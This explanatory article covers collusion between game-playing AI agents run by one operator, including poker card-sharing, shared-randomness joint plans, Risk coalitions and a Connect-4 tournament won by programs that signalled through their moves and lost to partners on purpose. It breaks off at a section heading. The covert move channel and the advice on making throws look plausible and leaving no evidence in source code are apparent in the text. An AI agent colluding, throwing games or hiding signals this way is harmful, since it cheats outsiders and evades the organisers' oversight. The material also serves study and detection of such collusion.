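# Collusion between AI agents run by one operator in multiplayer games: how it works, and how it can be detected or prevented

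## One operator, several players

Suppose two of the four players at a poker table are AI programs run by the same person, and the other two players think everyone is playing for themselves. If the programs share their cards, or coordinate when to raise and fold, the two people face a partnership they do not know about, and they lose money to it over many hands. This is collusion, which means coordination between players who ought to be competing, in a way that harms the other players. Casinos have a general rule against it, "one player to a hand", which requires each player to make every decision about a hand without help. Someone with a capable poker program can collude by running a second copy of it, whereas a human cheat has to find a willing accomplice.

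The same situation arises in board games, video games and tournaments between computer programs, so this section uses general terms. The *operator* is the person or organisation that controls one or more agents in a game. A *seat* is one player's place in the game or tournament, whether an online account, a submitted program or an agent. An *outsider* is a player the operator does not control. *Joint control* means that one operator runs several seats, whether or not they collude.

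The remaining terms come from game theory. *Private information* is what one player knows and the others do not, such as the cards in a hand. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation the player can distinguish. A *randomised strategy* makes some of those choices by chance, with set probabilities. In a *zero-sum game*, winnings and losses add up to zero, so one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. Poker is zero-sum apart from the house's fee. Games whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed total work the same way. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are in equilibrium when each picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability.

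### Three sources of gain

An operator with two seats can profit from shared information, from joint plans, and from the sacrifice of one seat for another.

In poker, programs run by one operator can gain an advantage by sharing information about their cards. A player with a pair of queens has to guess whether anyone holds a pair of kings or aces. If a partner program has just folded an ace and a king, those stronger pairs are less likely elsewhere, so the program with the queens can bet more confidently than an honest player could. The programs can share this information without a private channel. Farina, Celli and colleagues point out in *Ex ante coordination in team games* that partners who plan beforehand can use a publicly visible action to signal a fact about their cards.

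Partners can benefit from joint plans even in games without hidden information. In the board game Risk, all armies are visible to every player. Two partners can leave the border between them almost empty and send their armies against the same neighbour in the same round. A player without a partner would be likely to be attacked across such a weak border. If both programs start the game with the same random number and use it to choose their target, the other players cannot predict the target from the pair's past behaviour.

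Sacrificing one agent makes sense when the operator cares about its agents' total or best result rather than each agent's result. Murdoch and Zieliński, in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*, give the example of a knockout tournament with four players. Alice and Bob are equally good and secretly work together. Either of them would beat Carol and lose to Dave, but Carol would beat Dave. Alice plays Carol first, the winner plays Dave, and the winner of that match plays Bob in the final. If Alice plays her best, she beats Carol but loses to Dave, who then beats Bob. If she deliberately loses to Carol, Carol beats Dave and Bob beats Carol to win the tournament.

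*Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis* (Laasonen and Smed) describes a milder form of sacrifice, soft play, in which a group of players deliberately go easy on each other. The stronger form has decided real contests, including a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which one team's programs gave up points to one another.

### Why the two-player guarantee fails

A player worried about cheats would want a strategy that no opponent, or pair of opponents, could exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy gives this protection. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, explain that a player who follows one will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on the favoured side.

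Suppose that in equilibrium Ann wins an average of *v* per game and Ben loses *v*. By the definition of equilibrium, Ben has no better reply to Ann's strategy than the one he is already using, so with any other reply he loses at least *v* on average. Since Ann wins whatever Ben loses, she wins at least *v* however he plays.

This argument fails for two reasons when there is a third player. First, in an equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies alone, but two players may still gain by switching together. Second, the money Ben throws away may go to the third player instead of Ann, along with some of Ann's own.

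In one poker example, Ann has the best hand so far, while Ben and Cas each need another card to beat her. Ben's chances are so poor that he would save money by folding. If he calls anyway, Ann can end up worse off than if he had folded, because his mistake benefits Cas at the expense of both Ann and Ben. Poker writers call this implicit collusion, even though the players haven't agreed to cooperate. If one operator controls both Ben's and Cas's seats, the call is no longer a mistake, because the two seats together gain exactly what Ann loses.

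The Lemonade Stand Game, which researchers devised for tournaments between programs, is simple enough to show the size of the effect. Three players each choose one of twelve spots around an island, numbered like a clock, without seeing the others' choices. Each player scores the distance to the nearest rival clockwise plus the distance to the nearest rival anticlockwise, with special rules for shared spots. The three scores always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues work out what happens when two players always stand opposite each other, say at twelve and six. The third player then scores 6 wherever it goes, and the partners divide the remaining 18. At three o'clock, for example, the third player is three spots from each rival, and at one o'clock it is one spot from one and five from the other. Sharing a partner's spot also brings 6.

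Choosing a spot at random is an equilibrium strategy in this game if everyone does it, and each player then averages 8. A player who chooses at random against the pair averages 6, a quarter less. The pair used no hidden cards and sent no messages, so the whole loss comes from their joint plan. The new arrangement is also an equilibrium, since none of the three can do better by moving alone. The victim scores 6 on every spot even if it knows about the pact, so only the organiser could undo the harm.

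Six is also the lowest average that two opponents can force on a player who keeps choosing at random. A predictable player can do much worse. Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011), in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, describe a "sandwich", in which the victim stays at two o'clock while the partners take one and three. Under the scoring rule, the victim then gets 2.

In some games, a lone player is protected even when all the others collude. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) gives the exact condition for finite symmetric zero-sum games, in which all players have the same options and a fair result is zero. An equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy withstands coalitions only if that strategy guarantees one player at least zero when all the others work together. Otherwise, the others can raise their combined return by abandoning the equilibrium.

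The result in *Securing Equal Share* (2024) is more pessimistic. In some symmetric zero-sum games, no strategy secures a fair share against hostile opponents, even when those opponents must all use the same strategy as one another in every round. Both results concern the worst game of a class, so they don't establish how vulnerable an ordinary poker table is. But they do show that a careful player can't always find a strategy that makes the relations between opponents irrelevant.

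### What one operator has that a ring of cheats lacks

Most of what is known about stopping collusion comes from cases with several culprits, such as firms that fix prices or friends who cheat at cards. Such rings must keep their members cooperating. Murdoch and Zieliński note that their scheme appeals to all parties only if the winner can share the prize with the players who helped. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), who survey how institutions fight collusion in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, write that a stable ring also needs a way to detect members who cheat the others and a credible way to punish them.

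Authorities exploit this weakness by offering immunity to the first cartel member who confesses, which gives each member reason to fear the others. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN reported the others and escaped a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for the first AI agent to report a collusive pattern.

Offering immunity to a colluder who reports its partner may work between agents with separate owners. When one operator runs both agents, it collects all the winnings, so there is nothing to divide and no partner who might defect. An agent that reported the other would gain immunity but harm the operator, the only party that profits from either of them. The offer is then useful only if the operator is an organisation, because an employee can still report the collusion.

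The mathematics of team games fits one operator better than it fits a ring of separate people. It usually assumes that team members share a single goal, which is a simplification when the members are separate people. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) shows that a joint plan computed on that assumption can be unstable when the members' interests differ. When one operator controls every member, the assumption can be literally true. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, say that their model covers one agent controlling several resources that cannot communicate, which is a fair description of an operator whose programs sit in separate seats. But the operator has to build in the common goal, because a learning agent rewarded only for its own seat's winnings has no reason to lose to its partner on purpose.

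An operator can also write the plan into its programs before play begins. Sykulski and colleagues explain that the pact in the Lemonade Stand Game is difficult to reach without communication or prior agreement, and that independently entered programs are unlikely to be similar enough to coordinate on their own. Their own entry, EA2, therefore had to track its two opponents' moves, estimate which opponent was more predictable, and then either stay put or move to the side of the island opposite that player. An operator with two seats could skip these steps by writing "stand at twelve" into one program and "stand at six" into the other.

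Who runs the code determines how much more the agents can coordinate once play has started. On a poker site, the operator's own machines run both accounts, so each program can see the other's cards immediately. In a tournament where the organisers run every entry in isolation, the agents can coordinate only through a plan made beforehand and the moves that everyone can see.

Finally, the same program may play every seat. Each copy can then predict what its partner would do in a given situation by running its own code on that situation. Extra copies cost almost nothing, and penalties are somewhat less effective because, as Idowu and colleagues observe, a developer can respond to a sanction against one model by deploying a slightly altered version.

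### Joint control, tacit coordination and declared teams

An operator can run several players that do not collude. For example, five copies of the poker AI Pluribus played at a table with one human professional, and they could not deliberately collude because they had no information about who their opponents were.

The line is harder to draw when an operator picks one strategy for all its seats because it benefits them as a group. *Securing Equal Share* shows that in some games, opponents with identical strategies can hold a player below its fair share, so the copies would not need to exchange anything or even recognise one another. This is still coordination that harms the outsiders, since the operator chose the strategy for its joint effect. If the operator had trained each copy only to win for its own seat, this would be joint control alone.

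Tacit coordination differs from single-operator collusion because the agents have separate owners who have agreed on nothing. It was common in the Lemonade Stand tournaments. Each team could enter one bot and could not discuss the game with other teams, but the draft rules, *The Lemonade Stand Game*, expressly allowed bots to work out how to collude during play. Random play would put two of the three players opposite each other in about 23% of rounds, but Zinkevich and colleagues found this in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second.

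Idowu and colleagues report a similar result from economics, where independent pricing programs in a simulation learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In the lemonade stand game, the third player loses the same two points whether its rivals share an owner or came to cooperate independently. A record of the moves may therefore look much the same in both cases, so proving joint control will require evidence from outside the game.

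Declared teams coordinate too, but everyone knows who belongs to which side. In bridge, partners may pass information through their bids, but an opponent who asks what a bid means is entitled to a truthful answer. Brown and Sandholm treat the video game Dota 2, which has five players on each side, as a two-player game because teammates share one objective and can communicate freely. Counting each team as one player restores the two-player guarantee. Declaring the teams also lets opponents prepare for the team they will actually meet. The two people at the poker table can't do this, because each plays as if there were three opponents when there are really two.

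## What shared cards and joint plans are worth

An operator with two programs at a poker table can calculate the value of shared cards mostly by counting, and a worked hand shows how large that value is. Calculating the value of a joint plan takes some game theory, which also explains why the partners don't need to exchange messages once play has started.

### Seeing a partner's cards

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five face-up cards on the table, called the board. Suppose the board has four cards so far, two of them hearts, and one of the operator's programs holds two more hearts. In this example, the program wins if the last card is a heart, which completes a flush, and loses otherwise. The program has seen six cards, so 46 are unseen, and 9 of those are hearts. Its chance of completing the flush is 9/46, or 19.6%.

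Now suppose the partner program has folded and shares the two cards it held. That leaves 44 unseen cards. If both of its cards were hearts, 7 hearts remain and the chance of drawing one drops to 7/44, or 15.9%. If neither was a heart, the chance rises to 9/44, or 20.5%.

Whether the program should call an outsider's bet depends on how much the call costs relative to the pot. Suppose the pot holds 450 chips and calling costs 100. If the program's chance of winning is *p*, calling gains an average of 450*p* − 100(1 − *p*) chips, which breaks even when *p* is 100/550, or 18.2%.

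| What the program knows | Chance of the flush | Average result of calling |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own cards and the board | 19.6% | +7.6 chips |
| Partner folded no hearts | 20.5% | +12.5 chips |
| Partner folded one heart | 18.2% | 0 |
| Partner folded two hearts | 15.9% | −12.5 chips |

An honest player in this position calls every time. The informed program folds when its partner had two hearts, which saves 12.5 chips. But this happens in only about 3.5% of such hands, so the average saving is less than half a chip.

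The information is worth more when the decision is close. With 400 chips in the pot instead of 450, an honest player should fold, because calling would lose 2.2 chips on average. But when the partner has no hearts, which happens 64% of the time, calling gains 2.3 chips on average. A player who knows the partner's cards can call in those hands and fold in the rest, which earns about 1.5 chips per hand on average. That is small compared with the pot, but the operator can make similar gains at many decisions in every session.

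Partners who see each other's cards can also choose which of them should play the hand. Knudsen's *Impact of Collusion and Coalitions in RISK* describes how, in poker tournaments, the partner with the better hand plays on and the other folds early, so that the pair puts less money into the pot.

### Trapping an outsider between two raises

Sometimes the pair does better when both agents stay in the hand. In poker, a player cannot raise their own bet if everyone else only calls it. If a partner raises, the first player gets another turn and can raise again.

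Suppose each bet or raise adds 10 chips, with a limit of 40 per player in a round. The first partner has a strong hand and bets 10. The outsider calls. The second partner has a worthless hand but raises to 20, and the first partner raises to 30. The outsider now has to add 20 chips or fold and lose the 10 already in the pot. Two players raising each other usually means two strong hands, so an outsider with a decent hand may well fold. If the outsider stays, the second partner raises to 40, and the outsider has to add another 10 or fold.

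An outsider who stays to the end has put in 40 chips in this round instead of 10. If the strong hand wins, the second partner's chips move to the operator's other seat. If the outsider wins, the operator loses 80 chips instead of the 10 it would have lost if the second partner had folded immediately. Against an outsider who never folds, the trap therefore adds 30 chips to a win and 70 to a loss, so it is profitable only if the strong hand wins more than 70% of the time. An operator that sees both hands can estimate that chance better than an honest player who sees one.

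### A joint plan without messages

A much simpler game separates the value of a joint plan from the value of shared cards. Two partners and an outsider each secretly choose 0 or 1. If the partners choose the same number and the outsider chooses the other, the partners win 1 point from the outsider. Otherwise nobody wins.

Suppose first that the partners randomise independently, one choosing 1 with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*. If the outsider chooses 0, the partners win with probability *xy*. If the outsider chooses 1, they win with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). An outsider who knows *x* and *y* will choose whichever number gives the partners the smaller chance. If both partners toss fair coins, they win with probability 1/4 whichever number the outsider chooses.

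They can't guarantee more. Multiplying the two chances gives *x*(1 − *x*) times *y*(1 − *y*). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16. If both chances were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16, so at least one of them is 1/4 or less.

Now the partners toss one fair coin together before the game, where the outsider can't see it. Both choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails. They always match, and the outsider differs from them half the time whatever it does, so they win 1/2 on average. No plan guarantees more than this, because the outsider can also choose at random, and then even partners who always match win only half the time.

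The gap widens with more partners. If *n* partners all have to match, independent coin tosses win with probability (1/2)^*n*, and the same multiplication shows that partners who randomize independently can't guarantee more. With five partners, that is 1/32, while one shared coin still guarantees 1/2.

The coin lets the partners match without becoming predictable. Two programs that always choose 1 also match every time, but an outsider who notices this will choose 1 as well, and the partners will win nothing. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game with pennies and shows that if the outsider has to settle on its probabilities first and the partners know them, even independent partners can win at least 1/2, because both will choose the number the outsider is less likely to pick. An outsider who suspects nothing can therefore lose the full 1/2 to partners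 who have no shared coin.

The partners never send a message during the game. Game theorists call the coin a form of *shared randomness*, meaning a random number that all the team members know before play. Farina points out that they may not need to communicate beforehand to draw the number, as long as they can all read a common signal. For example, each member could feed the time from a clock into the same random number generator. A single operator can store the same list of random numbers in every program, so cutting the connection between the programs during play would not remove this advantage.

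### Three guaranteed values

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the general version of the first calculation. Let *n* partners share one goal, and let *U* be their combined average winnings, which are also the outsider's loss. Each partner *i* picks a randomised strategy *s*ᵢ, and the outsider replies with a strategy *t*. The *team-maxmin value* is the most the partners can guarantee when they randomise independently:

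*V*(independent) = max over *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ of [ min over *t* of *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *t*) ]

The inner part is the outsider's best reply to strategies it knows, and the outer part is the partners' best choice given that reply. Basilico and colleagues explain that the resulting team-maxmin equilibrium always exists in games with finitely many moves and is the team's best Nash equilibrium. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, proves that it exists under broader conditions, which also cover some games with infinitely many strategies.

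With shared randomness, the partners no longer choose *n* separate sets of probabilities. They list joint plans, each of which fixes what every partner will do in every situation, and draw one before play. Farina compares this to a team that writes its plans on paper, puts them in envelopes, and picks an envelope just before the game. If *μ*(*π*) is the probability of drawing joint plan *π*, the guaranteed value becomes:

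*V*(shared) = max over *μ* of [ min over *t* of the sum over *π* of *μ*(*π*) × *U*(*π*, *t*) ]

The outsider may know the probabilities, but not which plan the partners have drawn. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, studied this version for games in which players move in turn and hold private information. They also defined a third version, in which the partners can communicate during play. In their model, a mediator hears everything that any partner observes and tells each partner what to do next. If *σ* is a rule that turns these reports into instructions, then:

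*V*(messages) = max over *σ* of [ min over *t* of *U*(*σ*, *t*) ]

The three values can only rise in this order:

*V*(independent) ≤ *V*(shared) ≤ *V*(messages)

Giving partners a shared coin can't worsen the best result they can guarantee, because they can always ignore the coin and randomise separately. Letting them also talk during play can't worsen it either, because they can always keep quiet and follow the plan they drew beforehand.

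Communication adds value beyond shared randomness when a partner learns something during play. Suppose the outsider chooses 0 or 1, the first partner sees the choice, and the second partner has to guess it. If the first partner can send a message, the partners win every time. Otherwise their best plan wins half the time, however much randomness they share. In poker, partners can pass on part of what they know through their bets, so shared randomness may recover some of the value of communication.

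Basilico and colleagues found a limit on how much shared randomness can help in games where everyone moves once, at the same time, and no payoff is negative. If each player has *m* possible moves, *n* partners with shared randomness can guarantee at most *m*^(*n* − 1) times the payoff they could guarantee by acting independently. The matching game reaches this limit. With two moves each, *n* partners can guarantee 1/2 with shared randomness and (1/2)^*n* without it, a ratio of 2^(*n* − 1).

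The proof that the ratio never goes higher starts from the best shared plan and removes the shared randomness. One partner plays each move as often as in the plan, and every other partner chooses at random, with equal probability, among their moves in the plan. Each combination in the plan still comes up at least 1/*m*^(*n* − 1) times as often as before, so the partners keep at least that fraction of their winnings.

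Typical gaps are much smaller. In games with random payoffs and two partners playing against one outsider, Basilico and colleagues found that shared randomness raised the partners' guaranteed value by only about 15% when the players had many moves. The gap depends on the payoffs, though, and in one class of games modelled on firms that compete on price, it seemed to grow with the number of moves.

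Celli and Gatti found a similar contrast between the worst case and the average in games played over several turns. In a game with two partners and 2,048 possible endings, communication during play can be worth more than 45 times as much as shared randomness alone, but the average ratio in their random games of that size was below 2. These averages are a poor guide to card games like poker, because poker rewards players for knowing a particular card, while random payoffs rarely reward that or matching a partner's actions.

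### What the pair wins in small poker games

Researchers usually test team strategies on two small versions of poker. In Kuhn poker, every player gets one card from a deck with one card of each rank, and there is one round of betting with no raises. Leduc poker has three cards of each rank and two rounds of betting, and the dealer turns up a shared card between the rounds. In the versions below, everyone puts in one chip before the deal.

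*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much two partners with shared randomness can win from one outsider. In its algorithm, fictitious team-play, the team and the outsider take turns computing a best reply to the other side's average play so far. The algorithm approaches the optimal plan gradually, and the published values come from the thousandth round. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) then computed the optimum itself.

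The table gives the 2020 values in chips per hand. The last column is the average over the three positions, which is what the outsider would lose per hand if it played each position equally often. Honest players who did the same would each average zero.

| Game | Outsider acts first | Outsider acts second | Outsider acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
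| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

In Kuhn poker with only three ranks, the partners break even on average, whatever the outsider's position. With more ranks, they win a little when the outsider acts first or second and lose a little when it acts last, because acting last is an advantage. In Leduc poker, they win whatever the outsider's position. In the three-rank version of Leduc, the outsider loses an average of 0.305 chips per hand, almost a third of its one-chip ante.

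These figures are minimum winnings, because they assume that the outsider knows the partners have teamed up, knows the probabilities of their plans, and plays the best possible response. An outsider who thinks everyone is playing alone will usually lose more. The calculation also assumes that each partner sees only its own cards, so programs that share their cards can guarantee at least as much.

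The older approximate values differ enough from the exact ones to matter. In Leduc with four ranks and the outsider acting third, the partners lose 0.022 chips per hand according to the 2018 estimate, but win 0.085 according to the exact calculation.

These results are hard to extrapolate to real hold'em. Going from three ranks to four cut the average value in Leduc by more than half, whereas going from four to twelve raised it in Kuhn. The large value in the last row comes from a game with both fewer ranks and more raises, so the table can't separate the two effects. The results do establish that partners can take a substantial amount from a perfectly informed opponent in a game with hidden cards, without exchanging messages during play.

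Partners can also get most of the available profit with only a few joint plans. Farina and colleagues' 2020 study limited them to one, two or three, in each of which one partner follows fixed instructions while the other may randomise on its own. A single plan needs no shared randomness, and two plans need only one toss of a shared, possibly weighted, coin. For three, an operator could give its programs three sets of instructions and a common random number. In two-rank Leduc with the outsider acting first, one plan guaranteed 0.245 chips per hand, two guaranteed 0.704 and three 0.798, out of a possible 0.836. The jump from one plan to two somewhat overstates the value of the coin, because two partners who both randomised independently might do better than 0.245.

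### Why the best plan is hard to find

A joint plan has to work for partners who can't see each other's cards. Farina and colleagues describe such a team as a single player with a faulty memory, who knows the first seat's card when acting for that seat but has forgotten it when acting for the second.

The number of plans grows very quickly. In Kuhn poker with four ranks, each player can face four betting situations with each of four cards, and has two choices in each. Each partner therefore has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, complete plans, which makes more than four billion pairs, although many of these differ only in situations that never come up.

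An ordinary player has just as many plans but doesn't have to search through them. Against a fixed opponent, a player with a perfect memory can start at the last decisions in the game, find the best choice in each, and work backwards. This doesn't work for a team with private cards, which has to choose both partners' strategies together. What the second partner should do after a raise depends on which cards the first partner raises with, and which cards the first partner should raise with depends on how the second will respond.

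Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. Celli and Gatti prove that even finding a team's best reply to an opponent with a fixed strategy is hard, and that there is a limit to how closely any fast method can approximate it in the worst case.

How hard it is to find the best joint plan depends on what each player knows. In Goofspiel, all players start with the same hand and bid for prize cards that everyone can see. Farina and colleagues showed in 2020 that the optimal joint plan for this game can be found in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, which seems impossible for NP-hard problems.

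Better algorithms can now solve small poker games, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The 2020 algorithm starts with a few joint plans, computes the best way to mix them, and looks for another plan that would improve the mixture. It repeats these steps until no such plan exists, at which point the mixture is optimal. With the outsider acting third, it solved three-rank Leduc in a little over five minutes, while neither of the two earlier algorithms was close to a solution after six hours. The four-rank game took an hour and a half.

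More recent work replaces the forgetful team with an imaginary coordinator who sees only public information, not the players' private cards. The coordinator therefore gives each partner an instruction for every card that partner might hold, such as "raise with an ace or a king, fold with a queen". If the partner then raises, the coordinator and the rest of the team can rule out the queen. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) uses this approach for Kuhn and Leduc games in which two or three players collude against one.

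The list of possible instructions grows long when partners can hold many cards. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reduce the computation by merging decision points at which the coordinator has the same beliefs about the partners' cards. The 2026 paper shows how to build this smaller structure directly from the original game, without first constructing the coordinator's game, which is much larger.

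### When the operator sees every card

An operator that sees the cards at all its seats avoids the problem of the faulty memory. Against one outsider, its seats are in effect a single player who holds several hands, remembers everything and sometimes acts more than once in a row, so the game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Celli and Gatti show how to convert the original game into this form and solve it in polynomial time. Their program handled random games with more than 16,000 endings in under an hour, compared with a little over 2,000 when the partners could only plan beforehand.

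The most profitable form of collusion is therefore also the easiest to compute for a game of a given size. Real hold'em has far too many possible hands and bets for an exact solution, but the operator can use the approximate methods that produced expert programs for two-player poker if it adapts them to a player with more than one hand.

An outsider could use the same calculation to find a strategy that limits its average loss to *V*(messages) however the partners play. To do this, the outsider has to know which seats belong together and what information they share. Even that isn't enough if a second outsider is at the table, because the game then has three sides again.

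### Partners in Risk

In standard Risk, all armies are visible and players take turns. Celli and Gatti note that in games where everyone sees everything, the three guaranteed values are the same. No player needs to be unpredictable, because each can see the position and choose the best move, and partners have no private observations to share. Two programs with the same goal and the same way of choosing moves can therefore coordinate against one outsider by looking at the board.

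The partners' advantage comes from their common goal. Suppose three players have 12 armies each, and each shares a border with both of the others. A player who trusts nobody might put 6 armies on each border. Two partners can leave the border between them empty and each put all 12 armies on their border with the outsider. The outsider, with 6 armies on each border, is then outnumbered two to one on both, even though all three players have the same number of armies.

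Knudsen studied how such coalitions do in practice, using 75 online games of Risk. Each game had four human players and one neutral player that held territory but never attacked. The maps were larger than the usual Risk board, and some games partly hid other players' armies and territories. Risk allows alliances, so the players were not cheating.

Knudsen's basic definition of a coalition is two or more players who attack the same opponent in the same round or refrain from attacking each other for some number of rounds. Requiring complete peace was too strict, because allies sometimes fought to rearrange their borders or to reach someone on the other side. Knudsen therefore counted players as a defensive coalition if no more than 25% of their attacking was against each other, and as an offensive one if at least 75% of it was against a common opponent. Knudsen set these thresholds by comparing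 the game records with notes that experienced players had kept on their own alliances in 14 of the games. The thresholds still missed some explicit pacts, such as those between partners who swapped territories to collect bonuses.

To measure the effect, Knudsen ranked the four players by strength at the start and end of each coalition. A player's strength was the number of armies, plus 0.3 for each territory, plus the bonus armies due on the next turn. A coalition's score was the net number of places its members gained or lost. A pair that rose from third and fourth to first and second would score 4, and a pair that swapped places with each other would score 0.

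Knudsen found 767 coalitions. Members gained places overall in 30% of them, lost places in 17%, and had no net change in 53%. The average gain was about a fifth of a place per coalition. Coalitions that started with more than 60% of the total strength on the board tended to grow, and those that started with less than 40% tended to shrink.

This is weak evidence that the coalitions caused the gains. About 36% of them lasted only one round, and many of those may have been coincidences. Knudsen calculates that if players chose their targets at random, two given players would pick the same opponent in about 22% of rounds. But four players form six possible pairs, and with random targets at least one pair would share a target in eight rounds out of nine. Real players spread their attacks, which makes such coincidences less common. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out the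 reverse explanation, that players who were already doing well had less reason to fight each other.

Only one player can win at Risk, so human allies eventually have to turn on each other, and in 60% of cases the weaker member broke the coalition first. Two programs run by one operator have no reason to end their alliance before they have eliminated everyone else, so they could probably gain more than Knudsen's short-lived coalitions did.

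## How programs recognise a partner and lose to it on purpose

At a small table, an operator can tell its programs in advance which seats it controls. In a tournament with dozens of entries, a program may not know who it is playing, because it sees only the opponent's moves. If the operator wants some of its programs to lose to others, the losing programs must first recognise a partner from those moves, early enough that they can still lose.

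Two groups of researchers have published how their programs recognised partners and lost to them on purpose in real competitions. One group won a Connect-4 contest at Cambridge, and the other won prisoner's dilemma tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Neither group broke the rules, since the Cambridge rules didn't mention collusion and the organisers of the other tournaments had invited teams.

### Foxes, Chickens and Rabbits

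Murdoch and Zieliński developed their method for a Connect-4 competition that the Cambridge University Computing Society held in 2002. In Connect-4, two players take turns dropping tokens into the columns of an upright board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The competition's variant also let players pass. Every program played every other in a league, and the top five went on to a knockout stage. Each match consisted of six games, and the program that won more of them got two points, or each got one if they won the same number.

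Each person could enter up to ten programs. Three members of one research group each entered ten and coordinated all thirty, so the group acted as a single operator.

Because players can pass, nobody can force an opponent into a bad move, and the group found a strategy that always secures at least a draw. It pairs squares so that every possible line of four contains both squares of at least one pair. Whenever the opponent takes one square of a pair, the program takes the other, which keeps the opponent from completing a line.

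A program that draws almost every game won't win a league on its own. The group therefore divided its entries into Foxes, which were supposed to win, and Chickens, which deliberately lost to Foxes and drew with every other opponent.

Suppose the league has *x* outsiders who play perfectly, *c* Chickens and *f* Foxes. A win is worth *w* points and a draw *d*. To keep the totals simple, every program also plays a draw against itself. A perfect outsider draws with everyone:

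Outsider's points = *dx* + *dc* + *df*

A Fox draws with the outsiders and the other Foxes, but beats every Chicken:

Fox's points = *dx* + *wc* + *df*

The Fox finishes *c*(*w* − *d*) points ahead, so against perfect outsiders, one Chicken is enough.

Real competitions also attract weak programs, which Murdoch and Zieliński call Rabbits. A perfect outsider beats a Rabbit, but a Fox only draws with it, because Foxes play for a draw. With *r* Rabbits, the outsider gains *r*(*w* − *d*) points on the Fox, whose lead shrinks to (*c* − *r*)(*w* − *d*). The Foxes therefore win the league only if there are more Chickens than Rabbits.

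Deliberate losses are of little use in a knockout stage, so the group wanted to fill all five places in it with its own programs. Besides two Foxes and 24 Chickens, it entered four Roosters, which beat the Chickens and lost to the Foxes. The organisers broke ties in the knockout stage by processor time, so the group also made the two Foxes as fast as it could.

### A secret choice between safe moves

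The rules banned communication between programs, to stop entrants from getting help from a person or a more powerful computer. Each program received only the number of the column its opponent had chosen. The group therefore needed a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, and used the moves themselves. A program could also have signalled through the delay before each move, but other activity on the machine might have disturbed the timing.

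At many points in a game, several moves keep the draw safe. Suppose columns 2, 4 and 7 are all safe. The group's programs share a secret number (the key) and a generator that turns it into a fixed series of random-looking numbers. If the next number is 2, a Fox plays the second safe column, which is column 4. A Chicken with the same key can work out that a Fox would play there. An outside program that used the same drawing strategy and picked a safe column at random would choose column 4 only a third of the time.

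After ten moves, the Chicken checks whether its opponent has made every expected move. If so, it passes until the Fox wins. Otherwise, it plays on for a draw.

By that point, Murdoch and Zieliński counted between 960 and 5,760 possible sequences of moves, depending on which types of program were playing. That is about two choices per move. An outsider who picked among them at random would match the key by accident in at most one game in 960. (They write "at least", but their own count makes this the highest chance.)

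This estimate treats outsiders' moves as random, because the group knew nothing about how the other entrants would play. The expected choice changed from turn to turn because a real program might follow a simple rule, such as always taking the first available column.

The 28 Chickens and Roosters played about 4,400 games against outsiders. If they had mistaken an outsider for a partner in one game in 960, they would have thrown away only four or five games. In the actual competition, they threw away none this way. The opposite mistake, in which a Chicken fails to recognise a Fox, could come only from a programming error, because the moves always arrived intact.

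The Foxes didn't need to recognise anyone, because only the Chickens lost on purpose. The group removed the detection code from the Foxes to speed them up. Murdoch and Zieliński point out that this also left no evidence of collusion in a Fox's source code.

### The Connect-4 league table

The final table lists 43 programs with 84 matches each, which works out at two against every opponent. Murdoch and Zieliński class seven of the 13 outsiders as nearly optimal, because they searched ahead, and six as weak, because they seemed to play at random. With these numbers, the simple arithmetic above predicts the scores closely:

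| Type of program | Number | Predicted points | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2 | 140 | 142 |
| Rooster | 4 | 128 | 128 to 131 |
| Strong outsider | 7 | 96 | 88 to 99 |
| Chicken | 24 | 72 | 72 to 75 |
| Weak outsider | 6 | 70 | 54 to 71 |

The group took the first six places in the league and won the competition. Both Foxes scored 142, and the best outsider scored 99, a gap of 43 points. The formula gives 44, which is two matches times the difference between 28 helpers and six Rabbits.

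The Foxes won because of the helpers, not because they played better Connect-4. By the same formula, if the group had entered only its two Foxes, each would have finished about 12 points behind a perfect outsider, because it would have drawn with the Rabbits that strong outsiders beat.

A Chicken that suddenly passes at every turn is easy to spot if anyone looks at the game. In their conference slides, Murdoch and Zieliński suggest that Chickens could lose more plausibly, and only some of the time. Losing less often would make each Chicken less useful, so a group hiding this way would need more of them.

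### How much information moves can carry

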